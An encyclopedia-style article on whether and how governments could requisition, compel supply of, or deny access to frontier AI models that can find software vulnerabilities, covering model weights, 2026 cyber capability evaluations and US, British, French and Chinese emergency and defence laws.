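# State requisition of frontier AI models with offensive cyber capability

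## Models that can attack computers, and what a state could take

In a state requisition of a frontier AI model, a government uses legal authority to take the model, or the use of it, without the owner's consent, and normally pays for it. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at least as capable as the most advanced models of its time. The handful of companies that develop frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are known in the field as labs.

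State requisition of AI models became a practical question in 2026, when labs announced models that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and turn them into working attacks. A government has reasons to want such a model for its own agencies and to keep it from others. In February, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on military use. In June, Executive Order 14409 set up voluntary government testing before release, and later that month the Commerce Department issued an order to cut off foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) touches on all three measures, none of which took a model away from its owner.

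### The parts of a model

The central part of a model is its weights, the numbers set during training. When a user types a question, servers turn the text into numbers, use the weights to perform a very long calculation on them, and turn the result back into text. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

Labs rarely publish the size of their best models, so take a round figure. Suppose a model has two trillion parameters (each parameter is one learned number) and the lab stores each of them in one byte:

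2,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes

The model's weights fit on a portable hard drive. Copying them leaves the original intact, so the lab can go on serving customers while a second party runs the same model elsewhere. This makes the lab's loss much harder to name than that of a shipowner whose ship is requisitioned, who no longer has the ship.

The drive alone is of little use, though. The model can answer questions at a useful speed only if its weights are held in the fast memory of specialised chips. If each chip holds 200 gigabytes, the two terabytes of weights alone fill ten chips, and serving thousands of people at once takes many more. The lab does not have to own these chips. Customers of Anthropic's most restricted model of spring 2026 could reach it through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as through Anthropic's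 own. A state with large data centres, or with a contract at one of those firms, could supply the chips. It would also need the software that spreads the calculation over them, which the weights file does not contain.

Safeguards are the training, filters and usage rules by which a lab limits what its model will do. Someone who copies the weights gets the refusals that the lab trained into the model, but not the filters, which are separate programs on the lab's servers that check requests and answers. Usage rules bind only those who agreed to them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from a group that studies biological risks, gives a rare view of how these safeguards work separately. OpenAI supplied several variants of one model with different safeguards. With the outer filters off, an early variant rarely refused a set of dangerous biology requests. After SecureBio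 reported this, OpenAI sent an updated variant that refused all of them. A state that took the weights might therefore get a model that does nearly anything or one that refuses the work the state wanted it for, depending on which version was on the server.

A copied model stays as it was when it was copied unless people with skills, data and computing power comparable to the lab's continue the work. The lab's staff know how the model was trained, where it fails and how to adjust it, and they build its successor.

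### One skill, two uses

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not permit. An exploit is a working attack that uses a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so no fix exists when an attacker first uses it. Offensive cyber capability, in a person or a model, is the ability to find vulnerabilities and turn them into exploits.

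Defenders need almost all of this ability too. To repair a program, they must first find the flaw, and the surest proof that a suspected flaw is real and serious is a working exploit. Attackers do the same work, but then use the flaw instead of reporting it to the software's maintainers.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not train its model specifically for these skills, which "emerged as a downstream consequence" of general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, a lab cannot easily build a model that programs well but lacks these skills, and a state cannot take the cyber capability without the rest of the model. Special training can still improve the skills. OpenAI's November 2026 launch page, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes a dedicated security model trained to find and confirm exploitable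 flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set.

Experts disagree about whether attackers or defenders will gain more from the shared skill. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, as they did from earlier automated testing tools, but think attackers could have the advantage in the short term if labs release models carelessly. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Repairs have sped up. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented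 rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Because a patch protects only those who install it, Horne still expected a steep rise in incidents.

### How capable the models are

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before similar models spread. The company said the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years.

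These claims come from tests in which researchers put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and let it work alone. A second run of the model then judged whether each finding was real and important. Human specialists reviewed 198 of the reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total.

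Two comparisons with Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, show the size of the improvement better than the counts do. Given flaws already known in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In another test, the researchers ran models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst failure on a scale of one to five, where five means full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level three once, while Mythos Preview reached level five on ten programs, all fully patched.

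A lab has an interest in reporting impressive numbers, and outsiders could check few of Anthropic's because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and the company withheld the details. It published cryptographic fingerprints of its findings so that it could later prove it had them. The tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, therefore carry particular weight.

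AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In the first, a model must break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden marker. No model could complete the expert-level tasks of this type before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The second uses a cyber range, a simulated network where the model must chain many steps together. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed to finish another range, "Cooling Tower". Neither range had active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already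 had access.

A few weeks later AISI tested a later saved version, or checkpoint, of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A state that had copied the weights in early April would have held the weaker version, with no outward sign that a better one existed.

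The same publication estimates how fast the trend is moving. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the length of the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or nearly a sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both performed well above this trend. The test could hardly show how far above, because it contained only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

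Sceptics thought the alarm over Mythos was overdone. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, notes their argument that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's results support this. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The comparison is evidence against the idea that Anthropic had something unique, but it is a poor reason for calm, because Mythos is no less capable and two companies now have models at that level.

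AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range than those used in the April tests. It has stronger security controls and, unlike the earlier ranges, no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

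*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists substantial caveats. The simulated company had automated protection on its machines but nobody, human or AI, responding to incidents. It was small, it used no cloud services, and one standard protection was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the network's configuration also gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. OpenAI had disabled the cyber safeguards for the test, so the public would not have got the same behaviour from the model. This last caveat makes the test more relevant to a state that is thinking of taking a model, because the state would want the version without safeguards.

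OpenAI's own ratings agree with AISI's results. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that no earlier model had received that rating on the company's in-house scale of dangerous capabilities. The rating followed expert-led tests in which GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system kernel and built working exploits for them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, the version tuned for security work, only to approved customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) relays the company's figures. The model reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. These figures again come from the developer, though Mozilla, which makes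 Firefox, rated the 81 flaws itself and began shipping fixes.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the leading closed models in cyber tasks. In mid-2026 AISI estimated that the best of them, GLM-5.2, was 4 to 7 months behind. AISI's earlier internal estimate had been 6 to 10 months.

### What counts as requisition

A state requisitions property when it obtains the property or its use without the owner's agreement, under a law that allows this. This is narrower than the loose sense of "seizing" a model, which can cover any heavy-handed government action towards a lab. If the owner agrees freely, the transaction is a purchase or a loan, and if no law allows the taking, it is theft or espionage, even when a state is responsible. States normally pay for what they requisition, though payment is not essential to the definition. Payment distinguishes requisition from confiscation,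 which states mostly use as a penalty.

A state can achieve some of the same ends through other measures. Compelled supply is a legal order to provide a product or service. A compulsory licence is permission from the state to use protected intellectual property without the owner's consent, in return for payment. Secrecy and export restrictions limit who may learn about or receive something. An informal request has no legal force. The table shows the typical form of each measure, though statutes vary.

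| Measure | Who holds the model afterwards | Who may use it | Who is paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requisition | The state; the lab too, if the state takes only a copy | The state; the lab as far as the order allows | The lab, normally |
| Compelled supply | The lab | The state as a customer, and usually the lab's other customers | The lab, as a seller |
| Compulsory licence | The lab, and the licensee if it can get the weights | The lab and the licensee | The lab, through a fee |
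| Secrecy | The lab | The lab and people whom the state approves | Usually nobody at first; the owner may have a claim for losses |
| Export restriction | The lab | People whom the restriction does not cover, and others with a licence | Nobody |
| Informal request | The lab | Whoever the lab agrees to serve | Nobody, unless the parties sign a contract |

The row on compulsory licences omits a practical problem. A licence removes a legal obstacle to using something, which is enough for a patented drug because its formula is public. But labs keep their model weights secret, so a licence alone is of little use to a state that does not have them.

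### Use and denial

A state may take any of these measures to use the model or to deny it to others. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, expressed both purposes in one appearance in June 2026 (Stassis 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). Michael gave a reason for denial by calling models such as Mythos "cyber weapons" and saying their makers had to be careful with them. Michael also described a defensive use, saying that companies could let the government examine such models for 30 days, during which it might find weak points in the country's electricity grids or public hospitals.

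A state needs different legal powers to use a model than to deny it to others. To use one, it needs access to a running model, ideally with the safeguards loosened and the lab's engineers on call. It does not need to own the model, and it loses nothing if a bank uses the same model to repair its own systems. To deny the model to others, the state needs control over their access, which it does not get by having its own copy. Offensive use gives a state a reason to want both, because an intelligence agency that attacks through a zero-day loses its way in once somebody else finds and repairs the flaw. The agency therefore has a motive to keep the best flaw-finding model from everyone, including defenders at home.

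Denial would also work only briefly, if the measurements above are a guide. A second lab had a model on the same level weeks after Mythos Preview. With open-weight models some 4 to 7 months behind, an order against a single lab would delay wider access to the capability by months, unless the state could also restrain other labs and foreign developers. That delay may be valuable, since maintainers can use it to repair software. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to its partners on its own initiative, hoping for the same benefit.

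### Three test cases

Suppose officials arrive at a lab with a lawful order, copy the model's weights to a drive and leave. The lab still has its file, and its customers notice nothing. This is still a requisition, because the state has taken the use of the property without consent, and the lab has lost the power to decide who runs its model and on what terms. The state can now use the model, but it has not denied it to anyone else. If anything, the copy makes denial harder, since the file can now be stolen from two places. The officials would need chips, serving software and people to run their copy, which would start to become outdated immediately. The case would resemble the requisition of a ship only if the order also made the lab delete its own copies.

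Suppose the state orders the lab to run a private version of the model for a government agency, with the filters off and some refusals trained away. This is compelled supply, because the lab still owns and holds everything. The order is more demanding if that version doesn't already exist. Labs already sell something close to it. Since October 2026 Anthropic has offered qualifying security professionals three tiers of access with reduced blocking, and OpenAI supplies GPT-6 Cyber to customers it has approved. Ordering an existing product resembles ordering steel, but a version that the lab has never made, and perhaps objects to making, would require new work from its engineers. A power to take property does not obviously cover that work. The order becomes requisition when the state insists on having the weights in its own data centre, free of the lab's terms.

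Finally, if the state forbids the lab to release a finished model, the state receives nothing and the lab keeps the model. This is denial without requisition, however severe the loss. The lab may have spent heavily on training a product it now cannot sell, which can leave it with a financial loss similar to that from a seizure, but without the payment.

The definitions are hardest to apply when a government combines the last two cases by forbidding the lab to release the model to anyone else and ordering it to serve only the government. Each order on its own leaves the model with its owner, but together they give the state exclusive use of it. This achieves most of what a requisition would, without the state having to run the model itself.

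## Seizing a model: requisition and emergency powers

No US statute now in force gives the president a general power to requisition a company's property for national defence. Congress granted such a power in the Defense Production Act, which it passed in September 1950, a few months into the Korean War. Title II of the act let the government requisition "materials, property, and facilities", as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act* summarises it. A model's weights would very likely have counted as property. Title II lapsed on 30 June 1953, according to Levin's (2025) testimony to Congress on the act's history.

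Congress has renewed the rest of the act at least 53 times, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, but has never revived Title II. Officials can therefore use the Defense Production Act today to move government orders to the front of a lab's queue, but not to take its model.

### Plants whose owners refuse an order

Two older powers remain in force, and both let the government seize a factory from an owner who has refused a military purchase order. The broader one is section 3816 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Utilization of industry*, which dates from 1948 and can be used in peacetime. The president first decides that national security requires prompt delivery of "articles or materials" whose purchase Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. An agency then places an order with a firm that can make them and tells the firm which law authorises the order.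 The firm must put this order ahead of its other work to the extent the president prescribes.

If the firm refuses, delivers the wrong quality or will not sell at the price settled on, the president may take immediate possession of its plant and have an agency run it. The government pays a fair rent. Anyone who wilfully refuses commits a felony and risks up to three years in prison.

Orders above $25 million take longer. The president has to notify the Armed Services committees of both houses and then wait 60 days, not counting longer recesses. Either house may block the order during that period, but this power is probably void because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house cannot veto executive action on its own. The notice and waiting requirements may well survive. The government could avoid the delay by keeping its order under the threshold, which would be easier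 for one copy of a model than for a year of service to the whole Pentagon.

The other power is the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* provision, section 4882 of Title 10. It applies only "in time of war or when war is imminent", and the section does not define imminence. It has no $25 million rule, and the head of the department that places the order decides what price is reasonable. If a company refuses an order, the government may again seize its plant, paying a fair rent, if the plant makes arms or other necessary military supplies or could readily switch to making them.

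The government has used these laws as a fallback before. The Defense Production Act had lapsed in October 1990, so President George H. W. Bush relied on section 3816 and the forerunners of section 4882 to seek priority for military orders on the eve of the Gulf War.

Neither law fits a frontier model well. An army can take away the goods a factory makes, but a data centre produces answers, and the model's weights are more like machinery than a product. Government lawyers could reply that whoever seizes a plant gets its machinery too, and they might cite Emil Michael's description of such models as "cyber weapons" to argue that they count as "arms". The lab's lawyers would argue that Congress evidently knew how to include services when it wanted to, because it wrote "materials, services, and facilities" into the Defense Production Act but only "articles or materials" into section 3816.

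The lab can also easily keep its plant by filling the order. Both powers are penalties for failing to meet a demand for supply, so a government could not use them to surprise a lab or to take a model that the lab was willing to sell.

### Radio stations, cables and data centres

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606) does not require a prior refusal. For radio, the president only has to proclaim a war, a threat of war, a disaster or some "other national emergency". The government may then close a station, remove its equipment or put a department in control of it, with just compensation for the use. The power over wire communications, which Congress added in January 1942, applies only in a war or threat of war and ends no later than six months afterward. An owner who thinks the president's offer is too low receives 75% of it and can sue for the rest.

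The radio power also covers devices other than radio stations if they can emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz. Processors switch billions of times a second and leak radio waves in that band. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* points out that the definition could therefore arguably cover most of the servers used for AI.

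But the device must also be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress added this language in 1951 because an enemy might navigate by American transmitters, but servers can't be used that way. The institute addresses this problem by positing AI systems that help with navigation, but still rates the power as unlikely to be used. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, thought the courts would probably reject using the Communications Act to support even compulsory vetting of models, a milder measure than seizure, because it would stretch the law too far.

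The institute goes too far in stating that no president has ever used the radio power, though its application to computers is untested. Three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Franklin Roosevelt issued Executive Order 8964 on the use and control of radio stations, and it stood until 1947. In an opinion, the Justice Department had read the section as allowing the president to "take over and control the radio stations of the country". Roosevelt's later order on wire facilities required each department that used a facility to work out the compensation due.

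In a war, the power over wire communications would be more useful for blocking access to a model than for using it. A lab's customers reach its model through cables, so an order to close the lines into a data centre would cut them all off at once.

### Property with a foreign interest

Most US sanctions are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or in large part from abroad. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* section then lets the president block, regulate, compel or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals "has any interest".

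A foreign customer's contract with a lab clearly involves such an interest. It is less clear whether a foreign investor's shares do. Under ordinary company law, shareholders own part of the company but none of its assets, so a Canadian fund that invests in a lab has no claim on the weights. But the Treasury's sanctions regulations commonly define "interest" as an interest "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". A government lawyer would argue that a share in the lab's profits is an indirect interest in the weights that earn them.

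Even if that argument won, IEEPA would mainly let the government control the weights without owning them. A separate paragraph of the act, which Congress added in October 2001, allows the president to confiscate property, but only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has suffered a foreign attack. The property must belong to a foreign person, organisation or country that the president finds took part in the hostilities or attack. George W. Bush used the paragraph in March 2003 to confiscate Iraqi state funds already frozen in American accounts, and put the money towards rebuilding Iraq. An American lab is not a foreign person, whoever its investors are, so the president could not use the paragraph to confiscate its weights.

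The confiscation paragraph is the best evidence against a broader reading, in which the power to "compel" a "transfer" of property lets the president order a lab to hand its weights to the Pentagon. If the president could already transfer property to the government whenever a foreigner had some interest in it, Congress would have had little reason to write a separate confiscation power with such strict conditions.

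The Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) makes the bolder reading even harder to defend. The president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. Six justices held that the act does not authorise tariffs, because its long list of powers does not mention them and Congress grants that power expressly when it means to. Three of the six added that a president needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim a power of such economic and political weight, even in an emergency. Taxation has a special place in the Constitution, so a court could confine the ruling to tariffs, but the same reasoning would count against reading an unmentioned power of requisition into the list.

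IEEPA also excludes "information or informational materials" from what the president may regulate or prohibit. The Institute for Law & AI considers it unsettled whether this exception covers weights sent abroad. The statute's examples, such as publications, films, photographs and artworks, are things people read, look at or listen to. Weights can be used only by a computer, which is a fair reason to leave them outside the exception, though the words "regardless of format" favour the lab.

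### Seizure without a statute

A president who found all these laws too slow or too narrow might claim the power to seize a model without them. Harry Truman tried this with steel mills, and the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is still the leading case on such claims.

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills, a few hours before the steelworkers' union was due to begin a national strike. Little changed inside the mills. The secretary appointed each company's president as operating manager for the United States, and the order let the companies go on paying dividends. Truman reported the seizure to Congress, which took no action. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On 2 June, 55 days after the order, the Supreme Court ruled against the government.

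Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes allowed seizures, Title II of the Defense Production Act and the 1948 provision that is now section 3816, but the government admitted it had not met their conditions. It called the Title II procedure "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. In 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents a power to seize plants in labour disputes and had voted it down. The president's role as commander in chief did not authorise the seizure either, because keeping labour disputes from stopping production was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities". Black had no doubt that Congress could authorise such a taking.

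Lawyers today rely more on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who had advised Roosevelt as attorney general. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, Jackson conceded that undefined presidential powers hold "both practical advantages and grave dangers", and sorted cases by what Congress had done. Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer*, a teaching text, sets out his three categories. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", and the outcome is hard to predict. The president's power is weakest when he acts against the express or implied will of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category.

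A president might send officials to copy a lab's weights, citing only the danger of foreign cyberattacks. If the officials had first placed an order under section 3816 and the lab had refused it, the government could claim the first category, although it would still have to show that the section covers models. Without such an order, the government would argue that the seizure fell in the zone of twilight. Congress has never voted on seizing AI models, and it let Title II lapse in 1953 because the Korean War was ending, long before anyone could have considered model weights.

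The lab has the better argument. Congress has dealt with the seizure of private industry several times and attached a condition each time: a refused order, an imminent war, or a foreign owner who took part in an attack. A president who ignores those conditions because they are inconvenient is doing roughly what Truman did. The government's best reply is that Truman was responding to a domestic strike, while a foreign attack on American networks is much closer to what a commander in chief is responsible for. That might persuade a court during an actual attack, but it is a much weaker reason for taking a model in case one comes.

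Winning in court would also help a lab less than it helped the steel companies, which got their mills back. A judge can order the government to delete its copy of the weights, but neither the judge nor the lab can easily check that no copies remain. Seven or eight weeks would have given the government ample time to study the model and use it to find zero-days, and a court order could not erase that knowledge. The lab's best chance would be an injunction in the first hours. *Youngstown* helps here, because the government argued that the companies could simply claim money afterwards, and the Court answered that the damage from seizing a going business may be impossible to measure.

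### The Navy takes over radio

The United States has taken control of an entire new technology before. Congress declared war on Germany on 6 April 1917, and the next day the Navy took over the country's radio stations. A 1912 statute allowed this in wartime, with just compensation to the owners.

The Navy wanted to take over commercial radio stations before US entry into the war gave it a justification. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) describes a December 1916 letter in which the navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, urged Congress to buy every commercial station within two years. Daniels complained of interference and poor on-air discipline, and thought the stations had to be in government hands "before the first hint of possible hostilities". The largest operator, American Marconi, was a subsidiary of a British company, and officials came to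 believe that Britain meant to dominate radio after the war. Marconi replied that government competition would stifle invention. A bill that would have given Daniels much of what he asked for was still in committee when the United States entered the war.

According to the New York Herald (1918), the Navy used the network it controlled to send government orders, carry commercial traffic, intercept enemy messages and train operators. It also studied the messages that two German-built stations, at Sayville and Tuckerton, had handled before April 1917. Unlike the other stations, these two had been seized outright by the official in charge of enemy property, as Radio Broadcast recounts. A government that took over a lab's servers might likewise learn from the stored conversations of the lab's customers.

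The owners were entitled to compensation for wartime use, but the Navy went further and bought the stations of the Federal Telegraph Company, then American Marconi's coastal stations. It also persuaded the US Shipping Board to buy the radio sets on American merchant ships. Howeth writes that officials cited wartime necessity while working towards a permanent government monopoly. By the end of the war the government owned nearly all the coastal stations, and Congress had approved none of the purchases.

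Daniels then asked Congress to make the arrangement permanent. At a hearing in December 1918, Congressman Edmonds of Pennsylvania accused him of taking over the commercial systems without Congress's consent, after the committee had refused to advance a bill to buy them. The Republicans, who favoured private industry, had just won both houses. On 16 January 1919 the committee unanimously shelved Daniels's bill, and that July President Wilson approved returning the stations to their owners on 1 March 1920.

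The Navy did not return everything, because it had no obligation to give back what it had bought. Many places now had no commercial station, so Congress had to let naval stations carry private messages, first for two years and then, from 1927, permanently. The Navy's leaders, apart from Daniels, shifted to supporting a strong private company under American control.

Radio is a partly encouraging precedent for the law of requisition, because the statute set a trigger and promised payment, and the wartime control ended. It also shows how an agency can use temporary control to get permanent ownership, and how much the outcome depended on an election. The Navy would find a frontier model harder to run than a radio network. In 1917 it already had its own stations and trained operators, but no government agency today has a staff that trains frontier models.

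### Britain, France and China

Other countries kept the kind of general power that the United States gave up. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations. France rewrote the requisition chapter of its Defence Code in 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. China's National Defence Mobilisation Law dates from 2010. The table gives the main terms of each law.

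| | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or, through war or terrorism, national security; existing law must be inadequate or too slow | A present or foreseeable threat to the life of the nation, its people, territory or institutions, or a need to meet defence commitments abroad | A threat to sovereignty, unity, territory or security, followed by a formal decision to mobilise |
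| Scope | Property of any kind, which the state may requisition, confiscate or destroy | People, companies, goods and services | "Civilian resources", meaning the facilities, equipment and premises of organisations and individuals |
| Payment | With or without compensation, as the regulations provide | Compensation, traditionally for direct material loss and not for lost profit | Return after use, with compensation for damage and direct loss |
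| Review | Parliament must approve within seven days; regulations lapse after 30 days; courts can strike them down | Administrative courts, including urgent proceedings | Courts do not hear challenges to acts of state in defence matters |

The French law is the best suited to requisitioning a frontier model. It covers services and people as well as goods, so one decree could in principle require a company such as Mistral, France's leading lab, to hand over its model's weights and provide engineers to keep the model running. The government could act before an attack, because the law requires only that the threat be foreseeable.

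The British act is unusual in allowing confiscation without payment, though regulations made under it can be challenged under the Human Rights Act, which protects property. A cyberattack that shut down the banks or the electricity supply would meet the act's definition of an emergency, but the existence of a dangerous model might not, unless ministers could show that such damage was about to happen. The 30-day limit on regulations is also better suited to a power cut than to a model, though ministers can make new ones. Britain did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

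On paper, China has the most demanding trigger of the three, since the standing committee of the national legislature must first decide on mobilisation. But once it has, an owner has a duty to accept requisition and little prospect of getting a court to examine the reasons for it.

### One lab, two countries

A hypothetical lab is incorporated in Delaware, and a foreign investment fund holds 12% of its shares. The lab owns no data centres. It keeps one encrypted copy of its weights on rented servers in Virginia and another on rented servers near Paris, and its staff in California hold the keys.

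In peacetime, the government could start by placing an order under section 3816. If the lab refused, the president could seize any plant or facility "of such person". The lab's offices qualify, but the Virginia servers belong to the cloud company, which has not refused an order. The government would therefore have to argue that a rented cluster is the lab's facility too. Ordering the model from the cloud company would not help much, because the company has no right to sell it and no key to the files. If war were imminent, section 4882 would fit better, since it covers a plant when the firm "owning or operating" it refuses, and the lab operates the servers at least in part.

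Neither section reaches the Paris copy. US courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise, and neither section mentions plants abroad. Section 706 expressly covers only facilities within US jurisdiction. IEEPA reaches further, because it applies to any person subject to US jurisdiction as well as to property. If the foreign fund's stake or the French hosting contract counts as a foreign interest, the president could forbid the lab from using or transferring the Paris copy, and perhaps order the lab to bring it back to the United States. Distance would hardly matter, because a two-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes to cross the Atlantic at ten gigabits per second.

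The fund's shares are separate property. Under IEEPA, the president could freeze them, but could confiscate them only if the fund or its home state had joined in hostilities or an attack against the United States. In wartime, the Trading with the Enemy Act allows the government to take foreign-owned property on much wider terms. Seizing the shares would give the government 12% of the lab, with some votes and a share of the profits, but no right to take the model's weights.

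France could requisition the Paris servers by decree if it judged the threat serious enough. The stored files would be encrypted, and France would need the keys from people in California, where a French decree is hard to enforce. A running server is more valuable, because the weights normally sit unencrypted in the memory of its chips. If the US government ordered the lab to delete the Paris copy while the French government ordered the cloud company to preserve it, the lab's engineers could probably delete it remotely before French officials reached the building.

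## Compelling a lab to supply its model

A government that is not allowed to take a model can still order the lab to sell it. The main American law that permits such orders is Title I of the Defense Production Act, which stayed in force when the act's requisition title lapsed in 1953. Under a Title I order, the lab keeps its model, but the government decides whom the lab must serve first. In February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the act against Anthropic but then chose other penalties, so no court has ruled on how far Title I applies to a frontier model.

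### Priority, acceptance and allocation

Agencies use Title I mostly to get their orders filled first. It lets the president require a company to perform a defence contract ahead of any other contract, and agencies use this power by putting a rating on their orders. The Commerce Department's regulations have two ratings, DO and DX. Both outrank ordinary commercial orders, and DX outranks DO.

Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips serving customers, all of them busy, and the Pentagon places a rated order for a service that needs 8,000. The lab has to free those chips by slowing or cutting off service to other customers. It may not charge the Pentagon more than it charges for comparable work, and the act protects it from damages claims by those customers.

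Priority for government contracts would be useless if a lab could decline them, so Title I also lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of contracts by anyone the president finds capable of performing them.

The allocation power is wider still. The president may distribute "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent national defence seems to require. Officials used this power during the Korean War to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein examines all three powers in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), published the day after Hegseth's threat. He draws on James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, who described the sweeping wording of the allocation power as the sort that "executive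 branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching" and found that the government had barely used the power since the Korean War.

If a government wanted a model for itself alone, the requirement to show scarcity would be an obstacle. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). Chips can be scarce in this sense, but a model is hard to call scarce because anyone with access to the file can copy it.

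### Refusing an order, and the price of refusing

The Commerce Department's rules on accepting and rejecting rated orders are in section 700.13 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A supplier must normally accept every rated order. It must reject one that it cannot fill by the requested date, and it may reject one on several other grounds, three of which matter to a lab:

- The buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale or payment.
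- The order is for an item the supplier does not supply or a service it does not perform.
- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years.

These grounds apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so they protect a lab better against an overreaching procurement officer than against a determined administration. If Commerce overrode them, the lab would have to argue that the act itself does not authorise the order.

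Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and defying one is contempt. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the act applies to AI, thought Anthropic would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days.

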